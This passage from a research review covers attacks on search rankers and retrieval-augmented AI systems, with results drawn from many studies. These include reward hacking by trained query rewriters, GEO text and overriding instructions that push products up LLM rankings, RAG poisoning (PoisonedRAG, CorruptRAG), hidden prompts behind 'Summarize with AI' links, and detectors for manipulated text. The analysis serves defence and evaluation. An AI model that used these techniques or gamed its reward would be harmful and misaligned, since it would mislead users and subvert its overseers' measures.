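| Average score for clicked videos (*S*_pos) | 0.374 | 0.394 |

The penalty clearly shortened the rewrites. The small rise in reward is weaker evidence that they improved, because the reward as defined includes the penalty. By a rough calculation from the lengths and cut-off rates, the penalty takes about 2.4% off the first version's reward and about 1.1% off the second's, which would account for the whole rise. *S*_pos contains no penalty and rose by 5%, so the shorter rewrites don't seem less relevant, at least by the same relevance model's scores.

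The developers also use an automatic gate to decide whether each week's new model replaces the old one. Three reward measures must improve, and four stability measures must stay within set limits: the average length, the cut-off rate, and two measures of how predictable the model's word choices are. Over five months, the gate assessed 20 candidates and promoted 16. It held back the other four, one because its reward had fallen and three because of the stability measures alone.

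Wen and colleagues say a gate based only on reward would have promoted those three. But the reward measures for all three had barely changed, so they may have reflected ordinary drift. The pilot is better evidence for watching measures outside the reward, because its reward rose while the rewrites got worse.

Such measures are useful because training does not directly optimise them, but this is less true of length and cut-off rate now that the reward includes them. The developers also have to guess in advance what to measure. Monitoring length, for example, would not reveal that a rewriter had replaced useful words with better-scoring ones if the query stayed the same length.

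### Copying the query

A rewriter can also earn reward by leaving the query unchanged. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to rewrite queries for BGE, a dense retriever. The reward was the NDCG@10 of the search results, which depends on relevance labels and not on the retriever's own scores. When they reproduced earlier methods, the models tended to settle on copying the original query.

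Copying the original queries scores well because the retriever already handles them well. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, the original queries scored 66.3 out of 100 and untrained Qwen3-4B's rewrites scored 63.7. Wang and colleagues add that many retrievers were trained on these benchmarks and are sensitive to their exact wording, so even a sensible rewrite can lower the score. One earlier method also told the model to keep the original query if it couldn't find a better one.

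| Training set-up on HotpotQA | Queries changed (%) | NDCG@10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt that allows the model to keep the query | 50.9 | 67.1 |
| Prompt that encourages new rewrites | 95.1 | 69.4 |
| The same, with a small penalty for copying | 99.8 | 69.2 |

The better score in the second row suggests that the first model had missed useful rewrites. Wang and colleagues call the copying reward hacking, but it is much milder than the hedging at TikTok. It doesn't fool the retriever, and users get the same results as they would without a rewriter. Copying is also sometimes the right choice, which may be why the penalty slightly lowered the score. Wen and colleagues train their model on pairs that favour the original query when it beats every rewrite by a set margin.

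### Rewriting documents to improve search

Training a document editor on rankings doesn't have to favour one author either. Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite a whole collection so that searches find the right documents. The reward for a new version of a document is

$$r=\frac{1}{|Q^+|}\sum_{q\in Q^+}\Delta(q)+\frac{1}{|Q^-|}\sum_{q\in Q^-}\Delta(q)$$

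where *Q*⁺ contains queries for which the document is labelled relevant and *Q*⁻ contains queries for which it isn't. Δ(*q*) is the change in the quality of the top five results when the new version replaces the old one and every other document stays the same. A version stuffed with popular keywords might rise for the queries in *Q*⁻, but it would push better documents down and lose reward.

In tests on computer code and on pages with charts and tables, average search quality with OpenAI's smaller embedding model rose from 58.35 to 67.94 out of 100. When the same language models did the rewriting without this training, the score reached 64.23, so the training contributed less than half of the gain. On a large collection of ordinary text, the score with that embedding model rose only from 16.47 to 16.70.

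In a shorter training run on code, quality rose from 75.1 to 76.0 when the reward used only relevant queries, and to 77.3 when it also used irrelevant ones. Unlike the TikTok rewriter, the model didn't drift towards longer text during training. On one code collection, its rewrites averaged 382 tokens before training and 346 after, compared with 183 for the original documents.

### Telling exploitation from improvement

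The results from Uzan and colleagues show why transfer to other rankers can be a misleading test of whether an improvement is real. The table gives search quality on the pages with charts and tables.

| Rewriter | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 4B | OpenAI small | OpenAI large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 52.5 | 56.3 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on Qwen 0.6B | 57.4 | 57.7 | 52.2 | 57.7 |
| Trained on OpenAI small | 51.5 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 58.6 |

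Each rewriter improved results by more than four points with its own retriever and made them slightly worse with the small retriever from the other company. The gains with its own retriever were still real, because the scores were based on relevance labels. Conversely, a gain that transfers to other rankers may not be real. If many rankers score text higher for containing query words, a trick that uses those words will transfer well.

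A better test of whether the agent has improved is to have people, or a model that had no part in the reward, judge the relevance of its output. If only the ranker's score rises, the agent is more likely to be exploiting the ranker. The judge mustn't share the ranker's weaknesses, which rules out an LLM that gives credit for pasted query words.

In *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026), a prompted model rewrote lower-ranked documents over 20 rounds to resemble the winners in features such as length and number of headings. A judge from a different model family than the ranker and the rewriter graded quality, and its grades agreed moderately well with people's (a correlation of 0.58). Average quality hardly changed in several of the six subject areas, but the already weak link between resembling the winners and quality weakened further in all six. In the three areas where Gao and colleagues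 also tried random targets, the link weakened much less with those targets, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the change.

Control edits can rule out simple explanations for a higher rank. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), adding unoptimised text to a product description didn't raise its rank, so length alone couldn't explain why optimised text did.

A query rewriter has to be judged by the search results it produces, since a strange-looking query may still find the right videos. Wen and colleagues did this in live tests on randomly chosen users. When the system used the rewrites, people reworded their query and searched again significantly less often, and human raters preferred the new results in side-by-side comparisons. Neither measure depends on the relevance model's score, so together they are better evidence that the rewriter helps than any rise in its reward.

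## Machine-written content aimed at retrieval-augmented systems

Someone who searches the web sees a list of results and can skip one that looks suspicious, whereas a RAG system reads the top few texts itself and gives the user a single answer. To influence that answer, an author's text must rank high enough to enter the language model's context, meaning the passages it reads before answering, and must then change what the model writes. If the model reads five passages, a planted page that names the wrong villain in *The Lord of the Rings* has no effect if it ranks sixth.

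The chance of success is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{enters the context})\times P(\text{changes the answer}\mid\text{in the context})$$

Many experiments measure only whether an edited text changes the model's answer once it is in the context. Researchers fix a list of texts, swap one for an edited version, and compare the model's answers before and after. *From Experience to Skill* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) fixes the list deliberately, to remove noise from search results that shift for reasons unrelated to the edit. But the edit itself can push the page down the ranking. If an edited page changes the answer 90% of the time when it is in the context, but enters the context in only 20% of searches, it succeeds in 18% of searches, while a test with a fixed list would report 90%.

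### Tests with a fixed list

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means editing content so that AI answer systems retrieve, cite or recommend it more. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in a 2024 study and released GEO-bench, a set of queries paired with retrieved documents. They measured a page's visibility mainly by how much of the answer drew on it and how early. As Wu, Mao and colleagues summarise the results, adding explicit citations or key statistics made pages much more visible, while keyword stuffing often had no effect or reduced visibility. That suggests the answering model doesn't reward repeated words the way early search engines did. The results don't show how a retriever or reranker would have treated the edits, because the edited page was already in the context.

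C-SEO Bench (Puerto and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of rewriting on product recommendations and question answering, including cases where several competitors rewrite their pages at once. According to *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), its main findings were that changing how a page presents its content helped little and that the page's place in the list mattered far more.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. They took the ten products that Amazon's search returned and added text to the last one, written to resemble either a buyer's reasoning or a customer review. Four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3) then ranked the list. Without the added text, the last product never reached the top five. With the most effective text, it came first in 80.3%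 of trials and reached the top three in 86.6%. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the experiment did not test retrieval, since the edited product was guaranteed a place among the ten.

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 methods under the same conditions. (Their benchmark has almost the same name as the one from Aggarwal and colleagues, but the two are unrelated.) They used 729 items, mostly products, in lists of seven to ten, and let an attacker edit one description at a time. If *L* is the length of the list, the gain is

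$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{rank before}-\text{rank after}}{L-1}$$

so a move from last place to first counts as 1. Each rank is the median over ten random orderings of the list, because language models favour some positions. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from Llama 3.1 8B, the main ranker.

| Edit | Average gain | Moved to first place (%) | Gain with GPT-4o mini | Gain with a BGE cross-encoder |
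| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added text, improved by repeated tests on the ranker | 0.179 | 24 | 0.096 | 0.129 |
| Rewrite that combines all styles | 0.125 | 22 | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 15 | 0.071 | −0.103 |
| Added statistics | 0.090 | 10 | 0.048 | −0.029 |
| Added summary for a language model | 0.079 | 15 | 0.079 | 0.288 |
| Persuasive text, written once without feedback | 0.053 | 7 | 0.053 | 0.135 |
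| Text chosen with the ranker's gradients (RAF) | 0.026 | 6 | 0.013 | 0.046 |

In a list of ten, the best method gained about 1.6 places. Rewrites for fluency, simpler language or technical terms gained less than a fifth of a place. The gradient-based methods also did badly, even though they had access to the ranker's weights. Nimase and colleagues optimised the text with each method's own prompt rather than the test prompt, so an attacker who knew the test prompt might do better.

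Largely the same methods worked best with all four language models used as rankers (correlations of 0.84 to 0.94). Correlations between these models and the cross-encoder were much lower (0.17 to 0.59). Quotations helped with every language model but lowered a product by almost one place with the cross-encoder. The added summary worked best with the cross-encoder, probably because it restates the type of product and so matches the query better. Tuning a page for one kind of reranker may therefore lower its rank with the other.

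These figures also depend on scoring details unrelated to the attack. Nimase and colleagues scored the same set of edited texts with the original developers' script and with their own, and the average gain fell from 0.25 with the original to 0.05 with theirs. The scripts differed in prompt format, query wording and the handling of list order, and nobody has tested which of these mattered most. This makes comparisons between percentages from different GEO papers unreliable.

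### What a reranker does to poisoned collections

In PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues, the attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the collection. These texts are designed to be retrieved for that question and to make the model give the false answer. Each one combines the question itself, a form of query injection, with a passage that supports the false answer. The early tests did not include a reranker.

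Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, added a reranker to a retrieval-augmented system. They used 500 questions from NQ and planted five attack texts for each. Contriever retrieved 100 passages, a MiniLM cross-encoder reordered them, and Llama 3 8B answered from the top five. They had further trained the reranker on a thousand ordinary questions, with no attack examples.

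The paper reports an F1 score for how well the planted texts were retrieved. Since there were five planted texts and five places in the retrieved results, multiplying this score by five gives the average number of places the planted texts filled. The table gives that average, followed by the percentage of questions for which the model gave the false answer.

| Attack | No reranker: places held / false answers (%) | With MiniLM: places held / false answers (%) |
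| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions to the model | 3.8 / 67.2 | 0.0 / 2.4 |
| False passage alone | 1.4 / 37.0 | 0.9 / 27.6 |
| PoisonedRAG | 4.6 / 72.6 | 1.2 / 34.8 |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 4.7 / 85.8 | 0.1 / 3.0 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a language model | 4.5 / 85.0 | 0.8 / 27.2 |
| Yang and colleagues, passage only | 4.9 / 91.8 | 2.8 / 63.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, with character edits | 4.8 / 82.2 | 4.2 / 72.2 |

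The reranker cut PoisonedRAG's success rate by more than half. It reduced the success rate of CorruptRAG's fixed wording, which presents the correct answer as out of date, to almost nothing. The lowest success rate to expect here is about 2–3%, because the model sometimes gives the attacker's answer even with no planted text in its input.

This seems to contradict the injection tests, in which a pasted query often raised a passage's rank with the same type of reranker. Yang and colleagues describe adding the target question to every candidate before the reranker scores it, so a passage that already contains the question has no advantage. This step may explain part of the difference. Their main comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the reranker, so a system that adds a reranker but not this step may get less protection than the table suggests.

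The reranker was much less effective against the new attack. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o write coherent passages that answered the question directly but falsely, and these alone succeeded in 63% of cases. They then used access to the reranker to change about five characters per passage, or 1.3% of the text, which raised the success rate to 72%. On MS MARCO questions, the unedited and edited passages succeeded in 41% and 53% of cases, compared with 24% for PoisonedRAG.

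The stronger attack's success rate on NQ also depended on the retriever, falling from 72% with Contriever to 49% with BM25. The character edits alone did not always help. They added nothing on HotpotQA, where the plain passages already succeeded in 73% of cases.

### Product recommendations from start to finish

An attacker who wants a product recommended can also target a reranker that is a prompted language model. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested seven attacks on such a system, using Amazon product data. A retriever found ten products, Qwen3-8B reranked them, and the same model then recommended three of the top five. Before the attacker's edit, the target product ranked tenth, too low to reach the recommendation step.

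The first three columns of figures in the table come from the full system. For the last column, the ten retrieved products were fixed, so the edited product couldn't drop out. All figures are percentages, averaged over BM25 and a dense retriever.

| Attack | Still retrieved | In the top five | Recommended | Recommended with a fixed list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions that override the task | 59 | 21 | 15 | 44 |
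| Buyer's reasoning (from Jin and colleagues) | 95 | 68 | 54 | 50 |
| Review (from Jin and colleagues) | 92 | 61 | 47 | 55 |
| Text improved by repeated tests (TAP) | 88 | 43 | 40 | 57 |
| Three gradient-based methods | 71–77 | 2–5 | 1–2 | 1–2 |

Overriding instructions lost the most, because the extra text made the product description match the query less well. The reasoning text did slightly better in the full system than with a fixed list. It tended to repeat the user's query several times, an old trick that raised its retrieval scores, especially with the dense retriever, and helped it past the first search.

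The gradient-based attacks barely worked even with the fixed list, so retrieval can't be the main reason for what Yin and colleagues describe as their collapse in a realistic system.

Dividing the third column of figures by the second gives the chance that the model recommends a product once it has reached the top five. This is 72% for the overriding instructions, 76% for the review, 79% for the reasoning text and 94% for TAP. A model that picked three of five products at random would recommend each one 60% of the time. For the two methods from Jin and colleagues, most of the success therefore comes from getting into the top five, and less from any special influence over the final choice. (The comparison is rough, because edited products also tended to rank near the top of the five, where the recommending model favours them.)

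The reranker appears to help attackers here, whereas it hindered them in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. In a separate test with a fixed list, reranking raised the average success of the seven attacks by 16.5 percentage points, but the target product started last of ten, so reordering could only move it up. The differences between attacks are more informative, since the product ranked around seventh or eighth on average with the gradient-based text and around third with the other four attacks.

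That gap suggests the language-model reranker responded to persuasive text. The same model also made the recommendation, so text that worked on one would probably work on the other. The MiniLM cross-encoder had learned only to score relevance and had no instructions to follow. The two studies also differ in task, data and starting rank, so they don't prove that cross-encoders are safer in general.

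### Rewriting pages without knowing the query

The attackers in both studies knew the query in advance, which most website owners don't. Kim and colleagues built SAGEO Arena to test what ordinary rewriting does in a full search system when the rewriter is given only the page. They sampled 2,700 queries from nine datasets, collected Google results for them, and kept 171,003 web pages with their titles, descriptions, headings and other structured fields. In SAGEO Arena, BM25 retrieves passages, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reranker reorders them, and GPT-5 mini writes an answer with citations.

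For each query, the researchers picked one page from the reranker's top ten, had a language model rewrite it, put it back in the collection and ran the search again. They tried ten rewriting methods, eight of them from the 2024 GEO study. The table gives the percentage of pages that reached each stage.

| Edit | Top 20 after retrieval | Top 10 after reranking | Cited in the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
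| None | 58 | 100 | 50 |
| Body text, average of ten methods | 53 | 84 | 47 |
| Body text, improved fluency | 57 | 91 | 50 |
| Body text, AutoGEO | 37 | 58 | 39 |
| Structured fields, average of ten methods | 71 | 83 | 52 |
| Structured fields, added statistics | 75 | 86 | 54 |
| Both, average of ten methods | 67 | 75 | 48 |
| Both, with edits designed for each stage | 75 | 80 | 58 |

None of the ten methods raised the citation rate when it changed only the body text. In shopping, every method lowered the rate. Rewrites that used technical or unusual words, such as "somnolence" for "sleeping", did especially badly at retrieval because users search with common words.

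The fall after reranking is exaggerated because Kim and colleagues chose only pages that were already in the top ten, so any change in order could only push some of them out. This alone might account for a loss of about 9%, the share of pages that dropped out after fluency rewrites, which were supposed to leave the content unchanged. But with AutoGEO, 42% dropped out.

*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* introduces AutoGEO, which rewrites pages using rules learned from AI answers. The rewritten pages tend to be much longer, which BM25 penalises. With a dense retriever instead of BM25, the share of AutoGEO pages in the top 20 fell only from 68% to 66%. AutoGEO's poor result with BM25 therefore reflects the choice of retriever as much as the rewriting.

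An edit that suits the retriever may fail at later stages. Kim and colleagues had three models rewrite pages and recorded which model's version of each page ranked highest at each stage. Llama 3.3 70B wrote short pages full of keywords, averaging 296 words, while GPT-5 mini's averaged 782. Llama's version ranked highest most often at retrieval, for 42% of pages against 38% for GPT-5 mini. After reranking, Llama's share fell to 13% and GPT-5 mini's rose to 63%. In the answers, the shares were 7% and 73%. The Llama pages often mentioned the query's terms without answering the question, which seems to be why this reranker ranked them lower.

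### Why planted text changes an answer

If a chatbot repeats a false statement from a planted page, the reranker may have wrongly ranked the page highly, the collection may have had no competing source, or the answering model may have relied on whatever text it was given. Each cause needs a different fix. An attack's success rate alone doesn't show which cause was responsible, but some of Yang and colleagues' results do.

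The character edits are the clearest case of a fooled reranker. Changing about five characters in a passage leaves its meaning intact, but it raised the number of context places the attacker held from 2.8 to 4.2. When Yang and colleagues applied similar edits to CorruptRAG's fixed wording, its success rate rose from 3% to 42%, although this required changing about 20 characters per text.

Coherent false passages answer the question directly and in clear prose, which is what a reranker should rank first. A model that sees only the query and the passage has little means of checking whether the answer is true. A TREC assessor who didn't know the right answer might well give such a passage a 3. Ranking it first shouldn't be counted as a failure of the reranker, because the reranker was never trained to check facts.

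Attacks also work better when they have fewer competing sources. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that attacks weaken when the collection contains more texts with the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues gave the reranker 100 candidates instead of 40, the success rate of the coherent passages fell from 76% to 63%.

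An attacker can also make correct texts scarce in the context. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that most earlier attacks assume enough planted texts to outnumber the correct ones. If the context holds five texts, five planted texts can fill it. When Yang and colleagues planted a single text, their stronger attack still succeeded for 59% of NQ questions and 32% of MS MARCO questions.

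The system in these experiments was also weak. Without any attack or reranker, it answered only 33% of the NQ questions correctly. The coherent passages led it to give false answers to 92%, so at least 58 of those 92 percentage points come from questions it was already not getting right. The scoring looked for the expected answer in the model's first sentence and may have missed some correct answers. Planting a false answer is easier where the system had no good one than where it had a correct one, and a stronger system would give an attacker fewer of these easier cases.

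Yang and colleagues also isolated the answering model's role by changing the model while keeping the context the same. With MiniLM as the reranker and the same coherent passages, Vicuna-7B gave the false answer to 75% of the questions, Llama 3 8B to 63% and Qwen2.5-14B to 47%, a 28-point range that must come from the answering models. These are small, older models, and the best ones of late 2026 may be less likely to accept false claims in the passages, or at least able to answer more of the questions without them.

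### Deployed AI search

Outsiders can observe only the final answer of a commercial AI search system. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) describes attacks on such systems and notes that outsiders don't know what form of RAG they use. According to Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, these attacks could bias the answers of Bing Copilot and Perplexity. But Nestaas and colleagues used dummy websites and restricted the search to a domain they controlled, so the planted pages faced little competition for a place in the context. Their study is good evidence that text on a web page could influence commercial answering models in 2024, but weak evidence that such a page would have ranked on the open web.

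A 2026 study by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied TAS-B) measured manipulation in deployed search engines that use language models. According to Li and colleagues, the study found that the retrieval systems filtered out classic black-hat techniques, but text aimed at the answering model still worked. This fits the history of web spam, since commercial engines can still use their old defences against keyword stuffing and link farms in the initial filtering. A page that gets past them can contain persuasive text that no link-based measure would detect. The finding doesn't show that a neural reranker was manipulated, because the page may have ranked well for ordinary reasons.

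There are also real campaigns. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two from 2026, and *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a network of GEO content on the web.

In one of the two cases, a provider, Microsoft, reported that companies had put hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" links to steer assistants towards recommending those companies. A user who clicks such a link passes the prompt directly to the assistant. No retriever or reranker has to select it, so the attack exploits only the assistant's trust in the text, and better ranking would not stop it.

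In the other case, from the OECD's database of AI incidents, language models in China allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products after a GEO-style poisoning campaign. A fictitious product is an ideal subject for planted text because nobody else has written about it, so a user who asks for it by name will find only the seller's pages. If the models also recommended it to people who asked for the best product of its kind, the planted pages must have outranked or outweighed pages about real products, which suggests a failure of ranking or judgement. It is unclear from Wen, Zhang and colleagues' description of the incident report which kind of question users asked.

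A screenshot of a wrong answer proves only that the system as a whole failed, but a few further tests could narrow down the cause. The sources cited in the answer show whether the planted page reached the context. Asking about the same product in a more competitive category would show whether the page can beat real alternatives. Giving the model a fixed context containing the planted page and an honest one would show which page its answer follows.

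### Legitimate optimisation and its risks

Much generative engine optimisation (GEO) involves no false content. Search companies advise site owners to write clear titles, descriptions and headings, and Kim and colleagues chose the fields in their benchmark from such guidelines. Their most effective method puts key facts in those fields, states the main point at the start of the text and replaces vague pronouns with names. It raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%, and most of these changes would also help human readers.

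AutoGEO makes a similar case for cooperation between authors and answer systems. It aims to make a page more visible without making the answers less useful, and Wu, Mao and colleagues report that it largely achieved this on several sets of queries. SAGEO Arena's results cast doubt on how well it works with a BM25 retriever, but give no reason to think it is deceptive.

Manipulation is hard to filter out because honest and dishonest authors make the same edits. Li and colleagues point out that the features added by generative engine optimisation (GEO), such as statistics, citations and an authoritative tone, are also typical of good pages. A rewritten page can be accurate and still displace a better one, and filters for falsehoods or hidden instructions would not catch it.

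Whether an edit is legitimate depends largely on whether it adds something true and useful. A hotel that adds its real distance from the beach improves its page for everyone, while one that asks a chatbot to "add statistics" may get numbers that nobody has checked. The visibility measures in most GEO studies don't distinguish between these edits. Competition may also cancel much of the benefit, because only a few sources fit into an answer. If every hotel adds its distance from the beach, none gains an advantage, though users are still better informed.

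Wen, Zhang and colleagues accept that GEO isn't inherently harmful, but argue that it creates risks existing rules don't cover. One risk is concentration. A list of links lets users compare several sources, while an AI answer may mention only two or three products, so a small change in what the system retrieves can redirect many people at once. They cite a 2025 poll in which 60% of 1,437 US adults said they used AI to find information at least some of the time.

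They also warn about hidden advertising. Search pages label sponsored results, but when a chatbot draws on a paid blog post, the post's content reaches the user as part of a seemingly neutral recommendation.

Their remaining concern is that academic tests differ from what companies do. Most academic tests edit one page already in the context. Commercial GEO firms generate many likely versions of a customer's question, write content to match each one, and post it on outside platforms such as Reddit. They then query live systems repeatedly to see which brands and pages appear, and adjust the content. This process is closer to the agents trained on a ranker's output than to a single rewrite. A few of the posts may also reach the same context and seem to confirm one another.

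None of the experiments described above tests that situation with realistic posts from apparently independent sources. The closest is the attack with five planted texts per question, which had a 53% success rate on MS MARCO, compared with 32% for the version with one.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues want AI companies to disclose commercial influence in the answer, give people a way to contest what an answer says, and allow outside audits of live systems. They also want researchers to measure whether a product keeps appearing in answers over weeks, as the GEO firms already do. Disclosure would be the hardest to enforce, since an AI company usually can't tell from a blog post whether somebody paid for it.

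## Can manipulated text be detected?

A search company can screen texts before ranking them, without changing its ranker, as engines did with web spam. But the early spam classifiers worked on whole web pages, while a modern detector may have to find one pasted question in a 58-word passage. Screening can also do harm, because searchers can't find an honest text that the detector has removed.

### What the detectors measure

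| Detector | What it measures | What it should catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Term spamicity | How strongly the word counts suggest keyword stuffing, from 0 to 1 | Repeated query words |
| Perplexity | How hard the text is for a language model to predict | Random words and awkward substitutions |
| Linguistic acceptability | How grammatical the text looks to a model trained on good and bad sentences | Broken grammar and loose strings of words |
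| Trained classifier | How closely the text resembles known manipulated examples | The kinds of manipulation in its training data |
| Prompted language model | Whatever the prompt describes | Commands to the model, or obviously unrelated material |
| Authorship detector | Whether a language model probably wrote the text | Mass-produced or machine-rewritten pages |

A question pasted in once should get past the first three, since it is grammatical, easy to predict and hardly repetitive. Legitimate pages also contain whole questions, for example in FAQs.

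### Known and unknown attacks

In *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) built an early benchmark for these detectors. They used three published attacks to raise MS MARCO passages in MiniLM's ranking. One swaps words for near-synonyms, one puts a short string of words at the start, and one adds sentences linking the passage to the query. The test set pairs about 10,000 manipulated passages with their originals, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

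The table shows each detector's accuracy in per cent. The classifier is RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and it reads only the passage.

| Detector | Swapped words | Words at the start | Linking sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Term spamicity | 48.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| Perplexity | 74.5 | 59.7 | 50.8 |
| Acceptability | 80.9 | 80.3 | 58.7 |
| Classifier trained on all three attacks | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.1 |
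| Classifier trained on swapped words only | 99.8 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| Classifier trained on words at the start only | 55.6 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| Classifier trained on linking sentences only | 49.7 | 54.6 | 96.9 |

The classifier is nearly perfect on the attacks it was trained on but close to useless on most others. After training on swapped words, it caught none of the passages with linking sentences. It probably learned to recognise traces of word swapping, such as odd synonyms, that the other attacks don't leave. The acceptability model was not trained on any manipulated passages, yet it did better than that classifier on both of the other attacks, because clumsy attacks of any kind tend to damage the grammar.

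These attacks date from 2022 and 2023. The linking sentences came from BART, a small language model by today's standards, but were grammatical enough to bring the acceptability model down to 58.7%.

### Classifiers for planted text

Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers on the attacks they had used against rankers. Both training sets included the same kinds of passages with pasted queries or keywords, but the off-topic sentences in one were ordinary sentences from MS MARCO, while those in the other were toxic sentences written by a language model. Each cell below gives the error rate of the classifier trained on ordinary sentences, then that of the one trained on toxic sentences.

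| Collection | Honest passages flagged (%) | Pasted queries missed (%) | Ordinary off-topic sentences missed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DL19 | 1.2 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 26.3 |
| FiQA (finance) | 3.2 / 12.6 | 0.6 / 3.0 | 0.8 / 12.9 |
| SciFact (science) | 1.0 / 1.5 | 0.3 / 11.6 | 0.8 / 12.2 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER (climate) | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 10.2 | 0.7 / 18.2 |
| TREC-COVID (pandemic) | 1.4 / 1.2 | 0.2 / 1.0 | 8.9 / 23.7 |

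The classifier trained on ordinary sentences did well almost everywhere. It missed at most 0.5% of passages with planted keywords and at most 2.2% of those with a planted query, with the 2.2% on the medical collection NFCorpus. It clearly failed on TREC-COVID, where it missed 8.9% of off-topic sentences and 12.7% of toxic ones. Tamber and Lin suggest that unfamiliar subjects make detection harder, but that can't be the whole reason, because the scientific abstracts in SciFact were also unfamiliar and caused no such problem.

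The classifier trained on toxic sentences missed about a quarter of the ordinary sentences on both DL19 and TREC-COVID. It also became much worse at finding pasted queries in SciFact and CLIMATE-FEVER, although its training on pasted queries was unchanged. A small change in one part of the training data can evidently weaken a detector on a different attack. The classifier also flagged one in eight honest passages in FiQA, which consists of informal posts. Tamber and Lin think it mistook coarse language for planted abuse.

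Even the good results are for an attacker who doesn't try to hide the inserted sentences. Tamber and Lin pasted them in unchanged, so the surrounding text doesn't lead into them or refer to them. They acknowledge that an attacker could blend the sentence in, but they didn't test the classifiers on blended text.

### Why most alarms can be false

On DL19, the classifier trained on ordinary sentences flags 1.2% of honest passages and misses 0.8% of those with an off-topic sentence. How far anyone can trust its alarms also depends on how common manipulation is. If *p* is the share of manipulated passages, *f* the false-alarm rate and *m* the miss rate, the share of correct alarms is

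$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose 1% of passages are manipulated. Out of 10,000 passages, the classifier catches about 99 of the 100 manipulated ones, but it also flags 1.2% of the other 9,900, which is about 119. Only about 46% of the 218 flagged passages are therefore manipulated. That share falls to about 8% if 0.1% of passages are manipulated, and rises to 90% if 10% are.

The spam detector that Ntoulas and colleagues built in 2006 wrongly flagged 1.3% of legitimate pages, about the same rate as Tamber and Lin's classifier. Because nearly 14% of the pages were spam, 91% of those it flagged were spam. If only 1% of the pages had been spam, that share would have been about 39%. A company's own files probably contain far less manipulated text than the open web, so most of the files flagged there could be legitimate.

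False alarms matter less if the wrongly removed passages would have ranked low anyway. Chen and colleagues measured this by planting up to three manipulated passages among the 1,000 BM25 candidates for each query, removing everything a detector flagged, and ranking the rest with MiniLM. They scored the rankings by the position of the first relevant passage, where 1 means a relevant passage always came first.

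| Search results | Score |
| --- | --- |
| No manipulated passages | 0.392 |
| Manipulated passages, no detector | 0.360 |
| After the term-spamicity filter | 0.122 |
| After the perplexity filter | 0.273 |
| After the acceptability filter | 0.304 |
| After the classifier that reads only the passage | 0.384 |
| After the classifier that also reads the query | 0.345 |

The first three filters damaged the results more than the attacks did. The spamicity filter removed an average of 0.74 relevant passages per query, and most queries have only one. With looser cut-offs, these filters stopped harming the results but caught almost no manipulated passages.

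The classifier that reads only the passage recovered most of the lost quality, although most of the passages it flagged had not been manipulated. It flagged 1.6% of the unmanipulated candidates, or about 16 per query, while each query had at most three manipulated ones. Few of those 16 were relevant, so users lost little useful material.

Giving the classifier the query made it more accurate on single passages (99.4% against 98.0% without it) but worse for search. Chen and colleagues explain that manipulated passages are written to look relevant to the query, so the classifier learned to treat apparent relevance as a sign of manipulation. It then removed good answers, which also look relevant.

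### Fluent text from language models

Language models can manipulate a text without leaving the awkward wording that older detectors look for. In *Attack-in-the-Chain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 make small edits to documents, limited to 25 words per document, using higher-ranked documents as a guide. The edited documents had an average perplexity of 38.3, against 43.8 for the originals, so they were slightly easier to predict. The two distributions overlapped so much that any cut-off would have removed many originals or missed many edited documents.

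At one setting, a term-spamicity detector flagged 6% of the edited documents, compared with 39% of documents stuffed with query words. At the strictest setting, the rates were 38% and 90%. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the detector flagged the original documents, so it's hard to tell whether the strictest setting would be usable. Human annotators did little better than the detector. They judged 85% of a sample of the edited documents to be untouched, compared with 89% of the originals and only 12% of the keyword-stuffed documents.

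A search engine could also compare a page with its previous version, but a check for large changes in meaning would probably miss the manipulation. Liu and colleagues found that the edited documents stayed very close in meaning to the originals.

CRAFT, published by Bigdeli and colleagues in May 2026, trains a model to write sentences that raise a document's rank, and it gives a similar result. Documents containing these sentences had an average perplexity of 42.5 or 44.8, depending on the language model used, compared with 45.1 for the originals. Their acceptability scores were 0.8 and 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the originals. In a sample of 100 documents, a term-spamicity detector flagged them about as rarely as the originals.

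This is strong evidence that such filters can't stop fluent attacks, but it doesn't rule out other detectors. Bigdeli and colleagues didn't train a classifier on CRAFT's sentences. The 2023 benchmark suggests such a classifier might work well until the attacker switched models.

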